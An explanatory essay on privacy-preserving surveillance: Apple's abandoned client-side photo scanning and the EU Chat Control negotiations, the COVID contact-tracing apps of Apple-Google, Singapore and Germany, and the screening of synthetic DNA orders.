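On 5 August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones in the United States would check their owners' photos for known images of child sexual abuse. Apple had built its own private search and planned to release it within months, although American police had never adopted the private searches that cryptographers designed for them. Apple's method is a form of client-side scanning, in which a device checks content before encrypting or uploading it.

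Google, Microsoft and Facebook were already scanning for the same images on their own servers, where they could read every file. Apple's design would have revealed much less to the company, but it caused far more alarm, and Apple abandoned it. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that could have forced messaging services to scan in a similar way, and the European Union is still debating it four and a half years later.

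### How Apple's design worked

An ordinary hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so an offender could escape detection by resizing a picture. Apple's NeuralHash, a perceptual hash, used a neural network to give a picture and its resized or slightly cropped copies the same 96-bit number.

Each iPhone would store a list of hashes of known abuse images. Apple would first mask these hashes with a secret exponent, as in ordinary private set intersection. When the phone uploaded a photo to iCloud, Apple's online storage, it would attach an encrypted "safety voucher" containing the photo's hash and a low-resolution copy. Apple could open the voucher only if the photo matched the list, and the phone could not detect whether there was a match.

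Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) explains the protocol, and a simplified version in arithmetic modulo 23 shows the idea. Suppose Apple's secret exponent is 3 and a listed image hashes to 2, so the phone's list contains 8 (2³). For each photo, the phone picks a random exponent, say 2, and uses the photo's hash to choose an entry on the list. If that entry is 8, the phone squares it to get 64, which leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 23, and seals the voucher with 18. It also squares the photo's own hash and attaches the result to the outside of the voucher.

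If the photo is the listed image, the attached number is 4. Apple raises 4 to its secret exponent, gets 18 as well, and opens the voucher. If a harmless photo that hashes to 7 leads the phone to the same entry, the attached number is 3 (the remainder of 49). Apple then gets 4 (the remainder of 27), which doesn't open the voucher.

Apple could learn almost nothing even from an open voucher, because a second layer of encryption protected its contents. The phone used the same key for this inner layer on all of a person's vouchers and put a different piece of the key in each one. Apple needed about 30 pieces to rebuild the key. This technique is called threshold secret sharing, and it is easiest to follow with a threshold of two.

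Suppose the key is 7. The phone picks a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 4*x*, and puts one point from the line in each voucher: (1, 11), (2, 15), (3, 19). Anyone with two of these points can draw the line and find the 7. A line through (1, 11) alone could cross the axis at any value, so a single point reveals nothing about the key. Apple's version replaced the line with a curve that takes at least 30 points to determine.

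Phones would also send occasional dummy matches, so that Apple couldn't count an account's real matches until the account reached the threshold. Apple could then see low-resolution copies of the matching photos, but not of any others. An employee would review them and, if they showed abuse, close the account and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports.

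The vouchers were better protected than the photos they came with, because in 2021 Apple still held the keys to most of its customers' iCloud photos and could have read them under a court order. Many observers guessed that Apple meant the scanning to make full encryption of iCloud politically acceptable, though Apple didn't say so.

### One in a trillion

Apple promised that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be less than one in a trillion per year. With a billion accounts, that would be about one mistake every thousand years.

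Apple based the promise on a test and an assumed error rate. In its *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features* (2021), Apple said that the system had produced three false matches in 100 million harmless images and none in a collection of adult pornography. To be cautious, it then assumed an error rate of one in a million per photo, about 33 times the rate in the test of harmless images.

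If errors are independent, a library of *n* photos will contain λ = *n*/1,000,000 false matches on average, and the chance of 30 or more is roughly *e*^−λ × λ³⁰/30!. For someone with five million photos, the chance is about 3 in 100 trillion. It is this low almost entirely because of the 30-match threshold. If a single match had been enough, someone with 10,000 photos would have had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm. Among a billion such users, that would mean ten million people with false alarms.

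Open Privacy objected in *ftpsi parameters*, an independent analysis, that nobody outside Apple knew what the 100 million test images showed, and that a perceptual hash may not treat all kinds of pictures alike. Errors may also come in clusters, because software that confused one family's bath-time photos with something on the list might do so repeatedly.

The figure also did not cover deliberate attempts to cause errors. Within two weeks, developers had extracted a version of NeuralHash from Apple's published software, and researchers soon produced pairs of completely different pictures with the same hash. Others showed that small edits could change a picture's hash, hiding it from the scan. Apple replied that this was not the final version, and that its servers would check matching photos with a second, secret hash before any employee saw them. This second check would make it hard to frame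 someone with doctored pictures, but it would not find pictures that had been edited to avoid a match.

### A list that nobody can read

Critics of Apple's plan largely accepted its security proofs, as *Crypto in context* notes, but worried about what the proofs left out. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) made the fullest case. Its fourteen authors include Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, two of the founders of modern cryptography.

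Critics' main argument against scanning on phones is that owners cannot see what the scanner is searching for. It handles every hash the same way, whether the hash came from an abuse image or a protest poster, so a government that wanted to find people with the poster on their phones would only need to have its hash added. Even the company might not notice, because it receives the hashes from outside organizations and doesn't see the images they were made from.

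Abelson and colleagues also think the location of the scan matters. A company that scans its own servers can reach only what people have given it, while a scanner on the phone could reach everything they keep there. Apple planned to check only photos on their way to iCloud, but it could remove that limit with a software update. And because every phone would contain the scanner, criminals could study it and learn how to avoid it.

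Apple had anticipated some of this. It would use only hashes that appeared on the lists of at least two child-safety organizations in different countries, so no government could add one alone. According to iMore's *Apple shares a security threat review for its new CSAM detection feature*, the company would also publish a fingerprint of the list so that researchers could check that the copy on their phones matched Apple's. In a document that 9to5Mac quotes, Apple argued that a planted picture would have no effect unless somebody also forced its reviewers to report it. The company said it would refuse any government's demand to look for other material.

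These are serious obstacles to a government that acts alone and in secret, but much weaker ones to a government that acts openly, because a new law could order Apple to accept a national list and tell its reviewers what to look for.

Apple postponed the plan on 3 September 2021, saying that feedback from customers, advocacy groups and researchers had persuaded it to take more time and make improvements. It cancelled the plan on 7 December 2022, saying that companies could protect children without combing through personal data. On the same day it announced optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud photos, with the keys held only on the customer's devices. In August 2023 Erik Neuenschwander, the company's director of user privacy and child safety, explained the cancellation more fully in a letter to a campaign group. He wrote that scanning everyone's stored photos would create new openings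 for data thieves, and that searching for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance for other kinds, a danger Apple had played down in 2021.

Later events in Britain support the critics' fear of government demands. Newspapers reported that the government had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted data. Apple didn't build the access, but in February 2025 it stopped offering the new encryption to British customers.

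### Proving what is on the list

Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two senior technical officials in British intelligence, defended client-side scanning in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022), a paper they presented as their own opinion. They complained that both sides argued in generalities. Strangers grooming a child, offenders trading pictures and teenagers sharing pictures of each other are different problems, and a safeguard that fails for one may work for another. They found no reason client-side scanning could not be safe in many of these situations.

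Their answer to the problem of the hidden list resembles Apple's. Child-protection groups in several countries would vouch for the entries, and every user would get the same list. For grooming, they suggest a less intrusive measure, a language model that runs entirely on the child's phone. If a conversation looked dangerous, the model would warn the child and encourage her to report it, and nobody else would learn anything unless she did. This is the best idea in the paper for privacy, but it works only because the person being warned wants to avoid the harm. It is unlikely to work on someone plotting a crime, who would have to report himself.

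Ross Anderson, a critic of Apple's plan, replied in *Chat Control or Child Protection?* (2022). He doubted that the technology could do what governments wanted, and argued that the debate should start from the needs of children at risk of violence rather than those of intelligence agencies and software vendors.

Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer, at Princeton University, designed a system much like Apple's before Apple announced its own. They then wrote in the *Washington Post* that such a system was dangerous, partly because a government could easily change what the system looked for. In *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (2023), they and Sarah Scheffler worked out how much of this danger cryptography could remove.

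"Public Verification for Private Hash Matching" proposes three kinds of proof. In the first, outside groups certify the list of prohibited images, and the company proves that they approved every entry without revealing any of them. The second lets people check that a particular lawful picture is not on the list, such as the famous photograph of a man facing tanks near Tiananmen Square. The third guarantees that people whose photos the system wrongly matched will eventually find out.

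A company that could prove all this would deserve more trust than one that merely promised it. But a certificate proves only that certain groups approved an entry, not that the picture is really an abuse image or that nobody pressured those groups. Proofs of absence cover only the pictures that somebody thinks to ask about, so they would not protect a dissident's newly printed leaflet. The proofs also cannot stop a parliament from appointing new certifiers. Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer acknowledge that technology alone cannot settle whether to trust the list or the way the company uses it.

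### Known images, new images and grooming

Apple wanted to find copies of pictures that experts had already examined. The European proposal also covers new abuse images, which are on no list, and grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse the child. To detect either, a classifier has to judge content that no person has reviewed. The Commission's 2022 impact assessment gave accuracy figures for detecting known images, new images and grooming. The last column of the table gives the conditions in the EU's current temporary law, *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026).

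| Target | Method | Official accuracy figure | Before the company reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known images | Comparing hashes with a list | At most 1 false match in 50 billion | No human check required |
| New images | A classifier judges each picture | 99.9 per cent of flagged images are genuine, and the tool finds 80 per cent of abuse images | A person must confirm it |
| Grooming | A classifier looks for patterns in conversations | 88 per cent of flagged conversations are genuine | A person must confirm it |

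These figures come from people who made or sold the tools, and they measure different things. The first is a false positive rate. The other two give the share of alarms that are genuine, which falls when the danger is rare, as it did in the search for plotters. If, for illustration, half the pictures in the image classifier's test were abuse images, it would have wrongly flagged about 0.08 per cent of the harmless ones. On a service that carries a billion photos a day, 1,000 of them new abuse images, the same classifier would find 800 of those and wrongly flag about 800,000 other photos, so only about one alarm in a thousand would be genuine. Hash matching on the same service would produce one false match every 50 days.

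The human check would catch many of these errors, but it would show people's private pictures to strangers, and reviewers make mistakes too. In 2022 the *New York Times* reported that a father in San Francisco had photographed his toddler's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's classifier flagged the pictures, and Google closed his account and reported him. The company said its reviewers had not noticed any redness or rash. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google still refused to restore the account.

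In 2024 Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received about 205,000 tips from the American clearing house and judged only a little over half to be relevant under German criminal law. That share reflects the whole process, from scan to tip-off. It isn't an error rate for any one tool, because the tips mix known and new material and some concern pictures that are legal in Germany. Still, a false or irrelevant tip can bring an innocent person to the attention of the police.

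The temporary law requires companies to publish the error rates of each technology they use, and the first reports are due in early 2027. It also requires that software scanning text detect only suspicious patterns and be unable to deduce what a conversation is about. That condition made sense for keyword lists, but it is hard to apply to modern language models, which detect grooming well because they can follow a conversation.

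### The European regulation, 2022 to 2026

Under the Commission's proposal of May 2022, a court or an independent authority could order a service to search for known and new images of child sexual abuse and for grooming. An order could cover every user. Encrypted services were not exempt, so many would have had to scan messages on users' phones. A new EU Centre would keep the lists used for these searches.

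That July, the EU's two data-protection bodies, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, warned that the law could lead to indiscriminate scanning of almost all electronic communications. They also considered the error rates for new images and grooming too high for such an intrusive measure. In April 2023, lawyers for the Council, which represents the member states' governments, advised that the orders might violate the essence of the right to privacy. Scientists have sent several open letters against the plan, arguing that no scanner is accurate enough to use on hundreds of millions of people and that scanning phones defeats the purpose of encryption. Nearly 600 scientists signed the latest letter, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026). Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament,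 campaigns against the law.

The Parliament settled its position in November 2023. According to Paulic's *Political negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament over child sexual abuse*, companies would have to scan only when a court ordered it, and only the accounts of users already linked to child sexual abuse. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, took two more years to agree on its position. In November 2025 it dropped compulsory scanning and chose to permanently allow companies to continue voluntary scanning, which can cover all users. *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) documents the dispute between the Parliament and the Council from leaked papers.

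Voluntary scanning needs a legal basis because EU law protects the confidentiality of messages. A temporary exemption had allowed it since 2021. On 26 March 2026 the Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending the exemption (European Parliament, *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*, 2026), and it expired on 3 April. The head of Europol, the EU's police agency, expressed grave concern about the loss of material for investigations (Agence Europe, *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*). But Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced the next day that they would continue scanning (Agence Europe, *Four internet giants will continue to voluntarily detect child sexual abuse material*).

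Their motive was to protect children, but the episode shows that a legal limit alone does little to restrain a company that can already read the messages. Under Apple's design, by contrast, the company could not have opened a voucher below the threshold.

In July the Council brought the exemption back to the Parliament for a second reading, where rejecting it required 361 votes, a majority of all members. Tsai (2025), in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, a blog post with running updates, records that the exemption survived because only 314 members voted to reject it, while 276 voted against rejection. An amendment to limit scanning to suspects a court had identified also fell short of 361, with 322 votes for and 255 against. The Parliament did exclude end-to-end encrypted messages from the exemption. The Council adopted the amended exemption on 24 July, according to Digital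 Policy Alert's *Council adopted Regulation extending the ePrivacy derogation for child sexual abuse detection*, and it applies until 3 April 2028.

The permanent regulation was still a proposal on 5 December 2026. The Parliament, the Council and the Commission have agreed on most of it, including nearly all the rules for the EU Centre, but not on searches of private messages. The Parliament would allow searches for known images only, and only of specific users with a judge's approval. According to a Council note summarized in *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026), the Council's negotiators have no authority to accept the Parliament's targeted orders for private messages. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that by late November at least nine governments wanted companies to be free to look for known images, new images and grooming, while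 others would accept known and new images or known images alone. Markéta Gregorová, one of the Parliament's negotiators, says in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) that the courts would strike down any law permitting mass surveillance.

The treatment of encryption is not fully settled. Press reports describe encrypted messages as provisionally excluded, but Council of the EU's *Regulation laying down rules to prevent and combat child sexual abuse* (2026), a note from June, says that the regulation covers them without obliging anyone to decrypt them or provide access. The difference matters because a scanner on the phone reads messages before they are encrypted, so it doesn't need to decrypt anything. On 1 December a leak revealed that Ireland, which chairs the Council's meetings, had proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages in the rules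 on voluntary scanning. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports the German Bar Association's warning that this could allow companies to introduce client-side scanning. Ambassadors discussed the file on 2 December, and the negotiators are due to meet again on the 8th. If they don't reach an agreement, the temporary law remains in force.

### When there is no list

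In 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube extended hash matching from child abuse to terrorism by agreeing to share hashes of terrorist propaganda. A government could likewise list the known manuals for making a nerve agent and search phones for copies. But a match would be much weaker evidence of wrongdoing than a match for an abuse image. Possessing an abuse image is nearly always a crime in itself, whereas a chemist, a journalist or a customs officer might have a legitimate reason to keep a copy of a manual.

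Apple could also wait for 30 matches because people who collect abuse images tend to keep many of them. Someone plotting an attack may need only one document, and can change its hash by retyping it. Plans for a new kind of weapon would not be on any list of known files, so finding them would take a classifier like the ones for grooming. Those classifiers were trained on real conversations between offenders and children, and by the official figure 12 in every 100 of their alarms were still false. A classifier for an unknown weapon would have no real examples to learn from.

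A threshold would not fix such a classifier either, because its errors would not be random. Suppose it wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000, and a woman sends 10,000 messages a year. If the errors were independent, she would set off about one false alarm a year and would practically never reach the threshold of 30. But if she were writing a novel about a bioterrorist and discussing it with her editor, she might reach it in an afternoon. An actual plotter might go undetected because he discussed his plans with nobody.

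Anyone could have avoided Apple's planned scan by turning off iCloud Photos. This weakness is tolerable when the aim is to detect child abuse, because a scan that catches only careless offenders can still lead police to children who need help. A system meant to prevent a catastrophe would also have to catch people careful enough to avoid the scan.

The methods for certifying a secret list may be more useful against catastrophic threats than the scanner itself. Using the protocols of Scheffler and her colleagues, laboratories in rival countries could each approve the entries on a list of dangerous files and prove to the public that they had, while keeping the list secret from attackers. A government could then add a dissident's writings only if its rivals' laboratories agreed.

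## Contact tracing in the COVID-19 pandemic

In 2020, Apple and Google developed a monitoring system that millions of people chose to install. It warned people who had been near someone with COVID-19 without telling any authority who had met whom. Singapore's app for the same purpose, TraceTogether, let the government identify an infected person's contacts. Both systems ran at the same time against the same disease, so comparing them is a good test of whether a system's architecture can prevent it from being repurposed.

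Contact tracers try to find the people an infected person has met, so that those contacts can stay at home before they infect others. Tracers need to work quickly because about half of COVID-19 transmission occurred before the infected person had symptoms. Interviews are slow, and they miss contacts the infected person can't name, such as strangers on a bus.

### How exposure notification works

The Apple-Google system closely resembles DP-3T, a protocol that a group of mostly European academics published in the spring of 2020. *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* (Troncoso, Payer et al., 2020) describes three versions of it. In the one most like the Apple-Google system, each phone regularly picks a new random key (once a day in Apple and Google's version). It uses the key to compute a series of random-looking identifiers and broadcasts them over Bluetooth, changing to a new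 one every few minutes. Someone who picks up two identifiers but doesn't have the key can't tell from the numbers alone that they came from the same phone. Nearby phones store the identifiers they receive for 14 days, along with the signal strength, which roughly indicates distance.

Suppose two strangers, Anna and Ben, sit together on a train for half an hour on Monday. Ben's phone stores two or three of Anna's identifiers. On Thursday Anna tests positive, and the health authority authorizes her to report it. If she agrees, her phone uploads its keys for the days on which she was infectious, and a server publishes them. Ben's phone downloads all newly published keys, recomputes the identifiers from them and finds the ones it stored on Monday. If the signal was strong enough for long enough, the phone warns him. The server receives no information about Ben, and the app does not tell him whom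 he met or where.

The version of DP-3T that uses the least data derives each day's key from the previous one with a hash function, so that SK*ₜ* = H(SK*ₜ₋₁*). Anna's phone then has to upload only Monday's key. Anyone can compute Tuesday's key from it, but not Sunday's, because the hash cannot be reversed. However, anyone can also link all her identifiers from Monday until the upload. Apple and Google's system generates a new key each day, which limits this linking to a single day. The most private version of DP-3T prevents even that and lets Anna withhold her identifiers from Friday night, but every phone has to download more data.

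### How TraceTogether differed

TraceTogether phones also exchanged temporary identifiers over Bluetooth, but a central server issued them and could convert each one back into the user's permanent identifier. An infected person uploaded the identifiers her phone had received from others, whereas a DP-3T user uploads only her own. Anna's upload would therefore have let officials identify Ben. As more infected people uploaded their data, the server could have assembled a record of who had met whom, when and for how long.

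The two systems stored their data in much the same place. According to the opposition politician Sylvia Lim, TraceTogether kept encrypted records on people's devices for 25 days and then deleted them. The important difference was that Singapore's government could link the identifiers to individual people.

Singapore's TraceTogether app made it easy for officials to call contacts and follow up with them. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021) reported that more than 80 per cent of the population had downloaded the app or collected a small Bluetooth token that did the same job. Together with other digital tools, TraceTogether had cut the average time to trace contacts from four days to less than a day and a half.

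### How many lives the English and Welsh app saved

The best evidence on the decentralized design comes from England and Wales, where the National Health Service launched an app using the Apple-Google system on 24 September 2020. Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues (2021), in *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App*, studied its first three months. About 16.5 million people, 28 per cent of the population, used it regularly, and it sent about 1.7 million warnings. About 6 per cent of the people it warned later reported a positive test, close to the rate among contacts found through interviews. The app reached 4.4 contacts for each infected user who agreed to share her keys, compared with 1.8 for manual tracing.

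The researchers estimated the number of cases averted in two ways. The first was a model based on the number of warnings, the share of warned people who were infected, the timing of the warnings and how well people followed them. The researchers largely had to guess this last factor, because survey results varied widely. In one set of surveys only 11 per cent of people in quarantine said they followed the rules properly, while in others adherence was above 80 per cent. Assuming that quarantine prevented 61 per cent of transmission, the researchers estimated that 284,000 cases and 4,200 deaths were averted.

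The second estimate comes from comparing neighbouring districts that had similar case numbers before the launch but different numbers of app users afterwards. By this estimate, the app averted 594,000 cases and 8,700 deaths in a period when 1.9 million cases and 32,500 deaths were recorded.

The main doubt about the second figure is that people who install such an app may be more careful anyway. Districts with many users were richer and more rural, and uptake correlated with case numbers even before the app existed. Matching the districts removed that correlation but could not rule out later differences in behaviour. Wymant and colleagues thought the true figure was probably between their two estimates.

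At the end of October, a change to the app's settings nearly tripled the number of warnings per case. The effect estimated by the model was bound to grow after that, because the model multiplies by the number of warnings. The comparison between districts doesn't use that number, but it also showed a bigger effect. This is good evidence that the app itself was preventing infections, although a national lockdown and a new variant arrived in the same weeks.

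Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, extended the model to the whole first year. They estimated that the app had averted about 1 million cases (range 450,000 to 1.4 million), 44,000 hospital admissions and 9,600 deaths (4,600 to 13,000). Active users peaked at 18 million in July 2021, or 38 per cent of people aged 16 and over, but no more than 13.9 million ever had contact tracing switched on.

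For each day, Kendall and colleagues multiplied five quantities:

1. the number of warnings
2. the share of warned people who were infected
3. the part of their infectious period that remained before they would have found out some other way
4. the proportion by which they cut risky contacts
5. the number of cases in the chain of infection that each would otherwise have started

The app sent about 7 million warnings that year. If 6 per cent went to infected people, it warned 420,000 of them. If, for illustration, each still had half the infectious period left and halved their contacts, the effect would equal completely isolating 105,000 people. The app would then have prevented a million cases only if each of those 105,000 people would otherwise have started a chain of nine or ten cases.

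Nobody can observe those chains, so Kendall and colleagues modelled each one as a share of the cases still to come in that wave. An infection prevented early in a wave therefore counts for much more than one prevented late. They also assumed that the government would have imposed the same restrictions without the app, and that the cut in contacts was 60 per cent before the Delta variant and 40 per cent afterwards. The published range mainly reflects higher and lower values for this cut, so the true uncertainty is wider. Some of the researchers worked for the UK Health Security Agency, whose predecessor developed the app. However, the model leaves out some likely benefits, such as people keeping their distance to avoid a warning.

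Results elsewhere were more modest. *The epidemiological impact of the Canadian COVID Alert app* estimates that Canada's app prevented at most 10,894 infections and 101 deaths between March and July 2021 in the six provinces that used it most. A review, *Automated Exposure Notification for COVID-19*, concluded that it was still unclear whether such apps effectively reduce transmission. The English and Welsh app probably saved thousands of lives. Singapore's figures measure speed and uptake, so they can't show whether its design saved more lives.

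### The Singapore police and TraceTogether

On 8 June 2020 Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible for TraceTogether, said its data would be used "purely for contact tracing, period", according to Must Share News. But on 4 January 2021 Desmond Tan, a minister of state for home affairs, confirmed in his *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used* that the police could obtain the data under the Criminal Procedure Code. Balakrishnan told parliament the next day that he had "misspoken" and had not thought of the code.

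The police could repurpose TraceTogether's records without a software change or a new law, because their existing general power to demand data covered the records as soon as they existed. Lim (2021), in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, asked why nobody in the government had corrected the promise for months, given that several ministers had repeated it.

The police had asked for the data once, over a murder in May 2020. Tan (2021), in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, said they obtained nothing useful because the suspect hadn't installed the app. He also described a hypothetical case in which the police use contact data after a terrorist attack to find the rest of the group before it strikes again.

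On 2 February 2021, Singapore's parliament limited police use of contact-tracing data to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping and drug offences that carry the death penalty. Officials who misused the data faced up to two years in prison. The law also covered the country's digital check-in system and BluePass, a device for migrant workers. Only parliament could change the list of crimes, but Lim pointed out that some categories were vague. She also noted that Australia had chosen not to let its police use contact-tracing data at all.

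The law gave the police less power than the general code had, but more than the public had been promised. Fortune (2021) reported that public support fell after the disclosure. The government eventually shut the system down. According to *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, the government had deleted the personal data by 1 February 2024, except for the TraceTogether data from the murder case. The police will keep that data indefinitely in case somebody challenges the conviction or sentence.

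### Germany's Luca app

In Germany, the law clearly prohibited what the police did. Many restaurants and bars recorded their guests' contact details with an app called Luca, where guests checked in by QR code. Luca encrypted the reference to each guest twice, once with a key that the health departments shared and once with the venue's own key, so identifying a guest took both a health department and the venue.

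In November 2021 a man suffered a fatal fall after leaving a restaurant in Mainz. To find witnesses, investigators asked the local health department for guests' contact data from the Luca app. The department reportedly simulated an infection at the restaurant to release the data (Murphy, 2022, *Germany's Covid tracing app data used illegally by police*), and the police then contacted 21 guests. The state's data-protection commissioner said that the law allowed the use of such data only for contact tracing, and that the agencies had admitted their mistake (LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz, 2022, *Nach Erhebung und Nutzung von Kontaktdaten aus der LUCA-App durch die Staatsanwaltschaft*).

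According to DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022), Luca's developers said they often received requests from law enforcement and routinely refused them, and no other case was known in which the police had succeeded. So the split keys gave some protection. They failed in Mainz because the restaurant could not check whether the health department was telling the truth about an infection. If Luca had required a laboratory's digital signature on every positive test, the department could not have invented one by itself.

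Eight months earlier, Stadler, Lueks and colleagues (2021) had warned in *Preliminary Analysis of Potential Harms in the Luca Tracing System* that Luca relied on people following procedures, and that a dishonest operator of its central server could access any user's contact details and location history. Paper records were no safer. According to Science Media Center's *Luca-App*, Bavarian police had used restaurants' contact lists for unrelated investigations in 2020.

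### What the decentralized design prevented

| | Apple-Google system | TraceTogether | Luca |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an infected person shares | Her own phone's keys | The identifiers her phone received | The codes that locate her check-ins |
| Who can identify her contacts | Nobody, unless they come forward | The government | A health department and the venue together |
| What a court order to the server could produce | Keys of infected users | Records of who met infected users | Encrypted contact details and times of visits |

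The Apple-Google design made it impossible to get a list of someone's contacts from the server, because the server never received one. Police using a power like the one in Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code would have obtained only random keys. As 9to5Mac pointed out, the trick police used in Mainz would not have worked either, because the system doesn't record locations. If the police had uploaded keys from a phone that had been in the restaurant, the other guests would have received a false warning, but the police would still not have learned their names.

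Other kinds of surveillance remained possible but became harder. Each phone stored its own recent keys and the identifiers it had received, so investigators who seized two suspects' phones and extracted this data could have checked whether the phones had been close together in the previous two weeks. Someone who placed Bluetooth receivers around a town could also have traced an infected person's movements for a day once her keys were public, and a security camera beside one of the receivers might have shown her face. The companies could also have changed what the phones reported through a software update, though researchers would probably have noticed.

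Decentralization made it easier for users to snoop on each other. A user with a modified app could log the exact time of every encounter and later work out which acquaintance had tested positive. TraceTogether revealed less to other users because its server did the matching. *Privacy-Preserving Contact Tracing* (2020) therefore criticized DP-3T for favouring the privacy of contacts over that of infected people, and cited the cryptographer Serge Vaudenay's argument that decentralization creates new ways to attack privacy. The criticism is fair, but a government with a central database can search everyone in it at once, while a curious neighbour has to collect this information one encounter at a time.

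### What the private design cost

Health officials learned little from the app about where or how the virus was spreading. Troncoso and colleagues had ruled out using it to find hotspots, supply research data or check whether infected people stayed at home. They argued that proximity data could not show who had infected whom anyway. That is true of any single encounter, but records of where many encounters took place might have helped officials decide what to close.

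The lack of data also made it difficult to tell how well the app worked. Kendall (2021), in *Impact of NHS COVID 19 app*, wrote that her colleagues had "very little data to work with" because of the privacy protections. They could not see whether someone warned by the app stayed at home, or whether a human tracer had already phoned them.

Governments that wanted the design also had to accept conditions set by Apple and Google. Apple restricted how apps could use Bluetooth in the background, and it relaxed those limits only for apps built on the joint system. According to Kendall and colleagues, Google, Apple and Britain's privacy regulator all had to approve the English and Welsh app's design and the data it collected. In April 2021 the companies blocked an update that would have asked infected users to upload the list of venues they had visited. The companies' veto protected users from their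 own government, as the NSA's masks might have done if another organization had controlled them. But it also let two unelected companies decide what a health service could learn during an epidemic.

### Why it would not catch a plotter

Exposure notification worked because its users wanted the warning. Anna had little to gain from hiding her infection from strangers, and Ben wanted to know if he was at risk. Troncoso and colleagues acknowledge that infected people can avoid any system of this kind by not taking part or not uploading their data. But someone planning an attack has a strong reason to avoid it, and can do so by leaving their phone at home. The Singapore police are known to have sought TraceTogether data from only one suspect, who didn't have the app.

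A system that misses most encounters can still slow an epidemic. If 28 per cent of people use an app and mix at random with everyone else, only about 8 per cent of encounters are between two users. In the app's first three months, 72 per cent of infected users agreed to share their keys, so fewer than 6 per cent of encounters could lead to a warning. That was enough to prevent many infections, because each infection avoided prevents others. A system that detected only 6 per cent of plots would be almost useless against the easily made weapons Bostrom describes.

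False alarms also did little harm. About 94 per cent of the people the app warned in its first three months did not report a positive test afterwards, and they usually only had to spend some days at home. Even that frustrated people. So many warnings went out in the summer of 2021 that newspapers called it a "pingdemic", and the number of phones with contact tracing switched on fell from 13.9 million in June to 10.6 million in September. A mistaken police visit would be much worse, and nobody could opt out of it.

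The Apple-Google system never reveals a person's contacts to anyone else. This protected it from the police, but would also make it useless in Tan's terrorism example, where finding the other members of a terrorist group requires revealing a person's contacts. The encrypted contact chaining that Segal and colleagues designed for phone records is a closer model, because it can identify people who don't cooperate, provided several agencies agree.

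Exposure notification could be more useful once an attack has begun. If an attacker released a virus that spread at close range, the same apps could slow it as soon as a reliable test existed, even if nobody knew who released it.

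## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Contact-tracing apps could slow an engineered epidemic once it had begun, but the companies that make synthetic DNA may be able to stop somebody from starting one. A biologist orders DNA by entering its sequence on a company's website. Before making it, many companies compare the sequence with those of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins, and check who the customer is. This screening examines orders instead of people's lives, yet few monitoring systems in everyday use come closer to detecting preparations for mass killing.

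### Where a design becomes an object

A DNA sequence cannot infect anyone while it exists only as a computer file. In *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, Murphy, Wheeler and Horvitz call synthesis a "key choke point" because it turns digital designs into physical instructions. Many biological projects require this step, whether the designer is a vaccine company or a terrorist.

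Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, trace the concern to 2002, when scientists synthesized poliovirus. DNA then cost more than $10 per base pair, or letter of genetic code. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024) report in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* that the price has since fallen more than a thousandfold and that the number of people with the necessary skills has grown from dozens to many thousands. EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025) gives delivery times of a day for short pieces in many parts of the world and about a week for whole genes.

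In 2006 a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without properly vetting the purchase (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*). Companies began screening orders voluntarily in the following years. Baum and colleagues estimate that members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the main industry group, monitor 80 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis.

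In ordinary screening, the provider reads the order. Its software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins and flags close matches for review, according to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*. The provider also checks whether the customer's institution is legitimate and the stated purpose plausible. *Beyond sequence similarity* notes that sequence comparison flags some harmless sequences only because they come from a regulated organism, and can miss dangerous ones that resemble nothing in the databases.

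### Two secrets

An order may contain the design of an unreleased drug, which would be valuable to a competitor. The provider has to know the sequence to make it, but customers have less reason to trust an outside screening service. Some customers buy a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA in their own laboratory, partly to keep their designs secret.

The other secret is the list of dangerous sequences. If it were published, attackers could learn which newly discovered viruses experts fear most, and could use the list to avoid a match.

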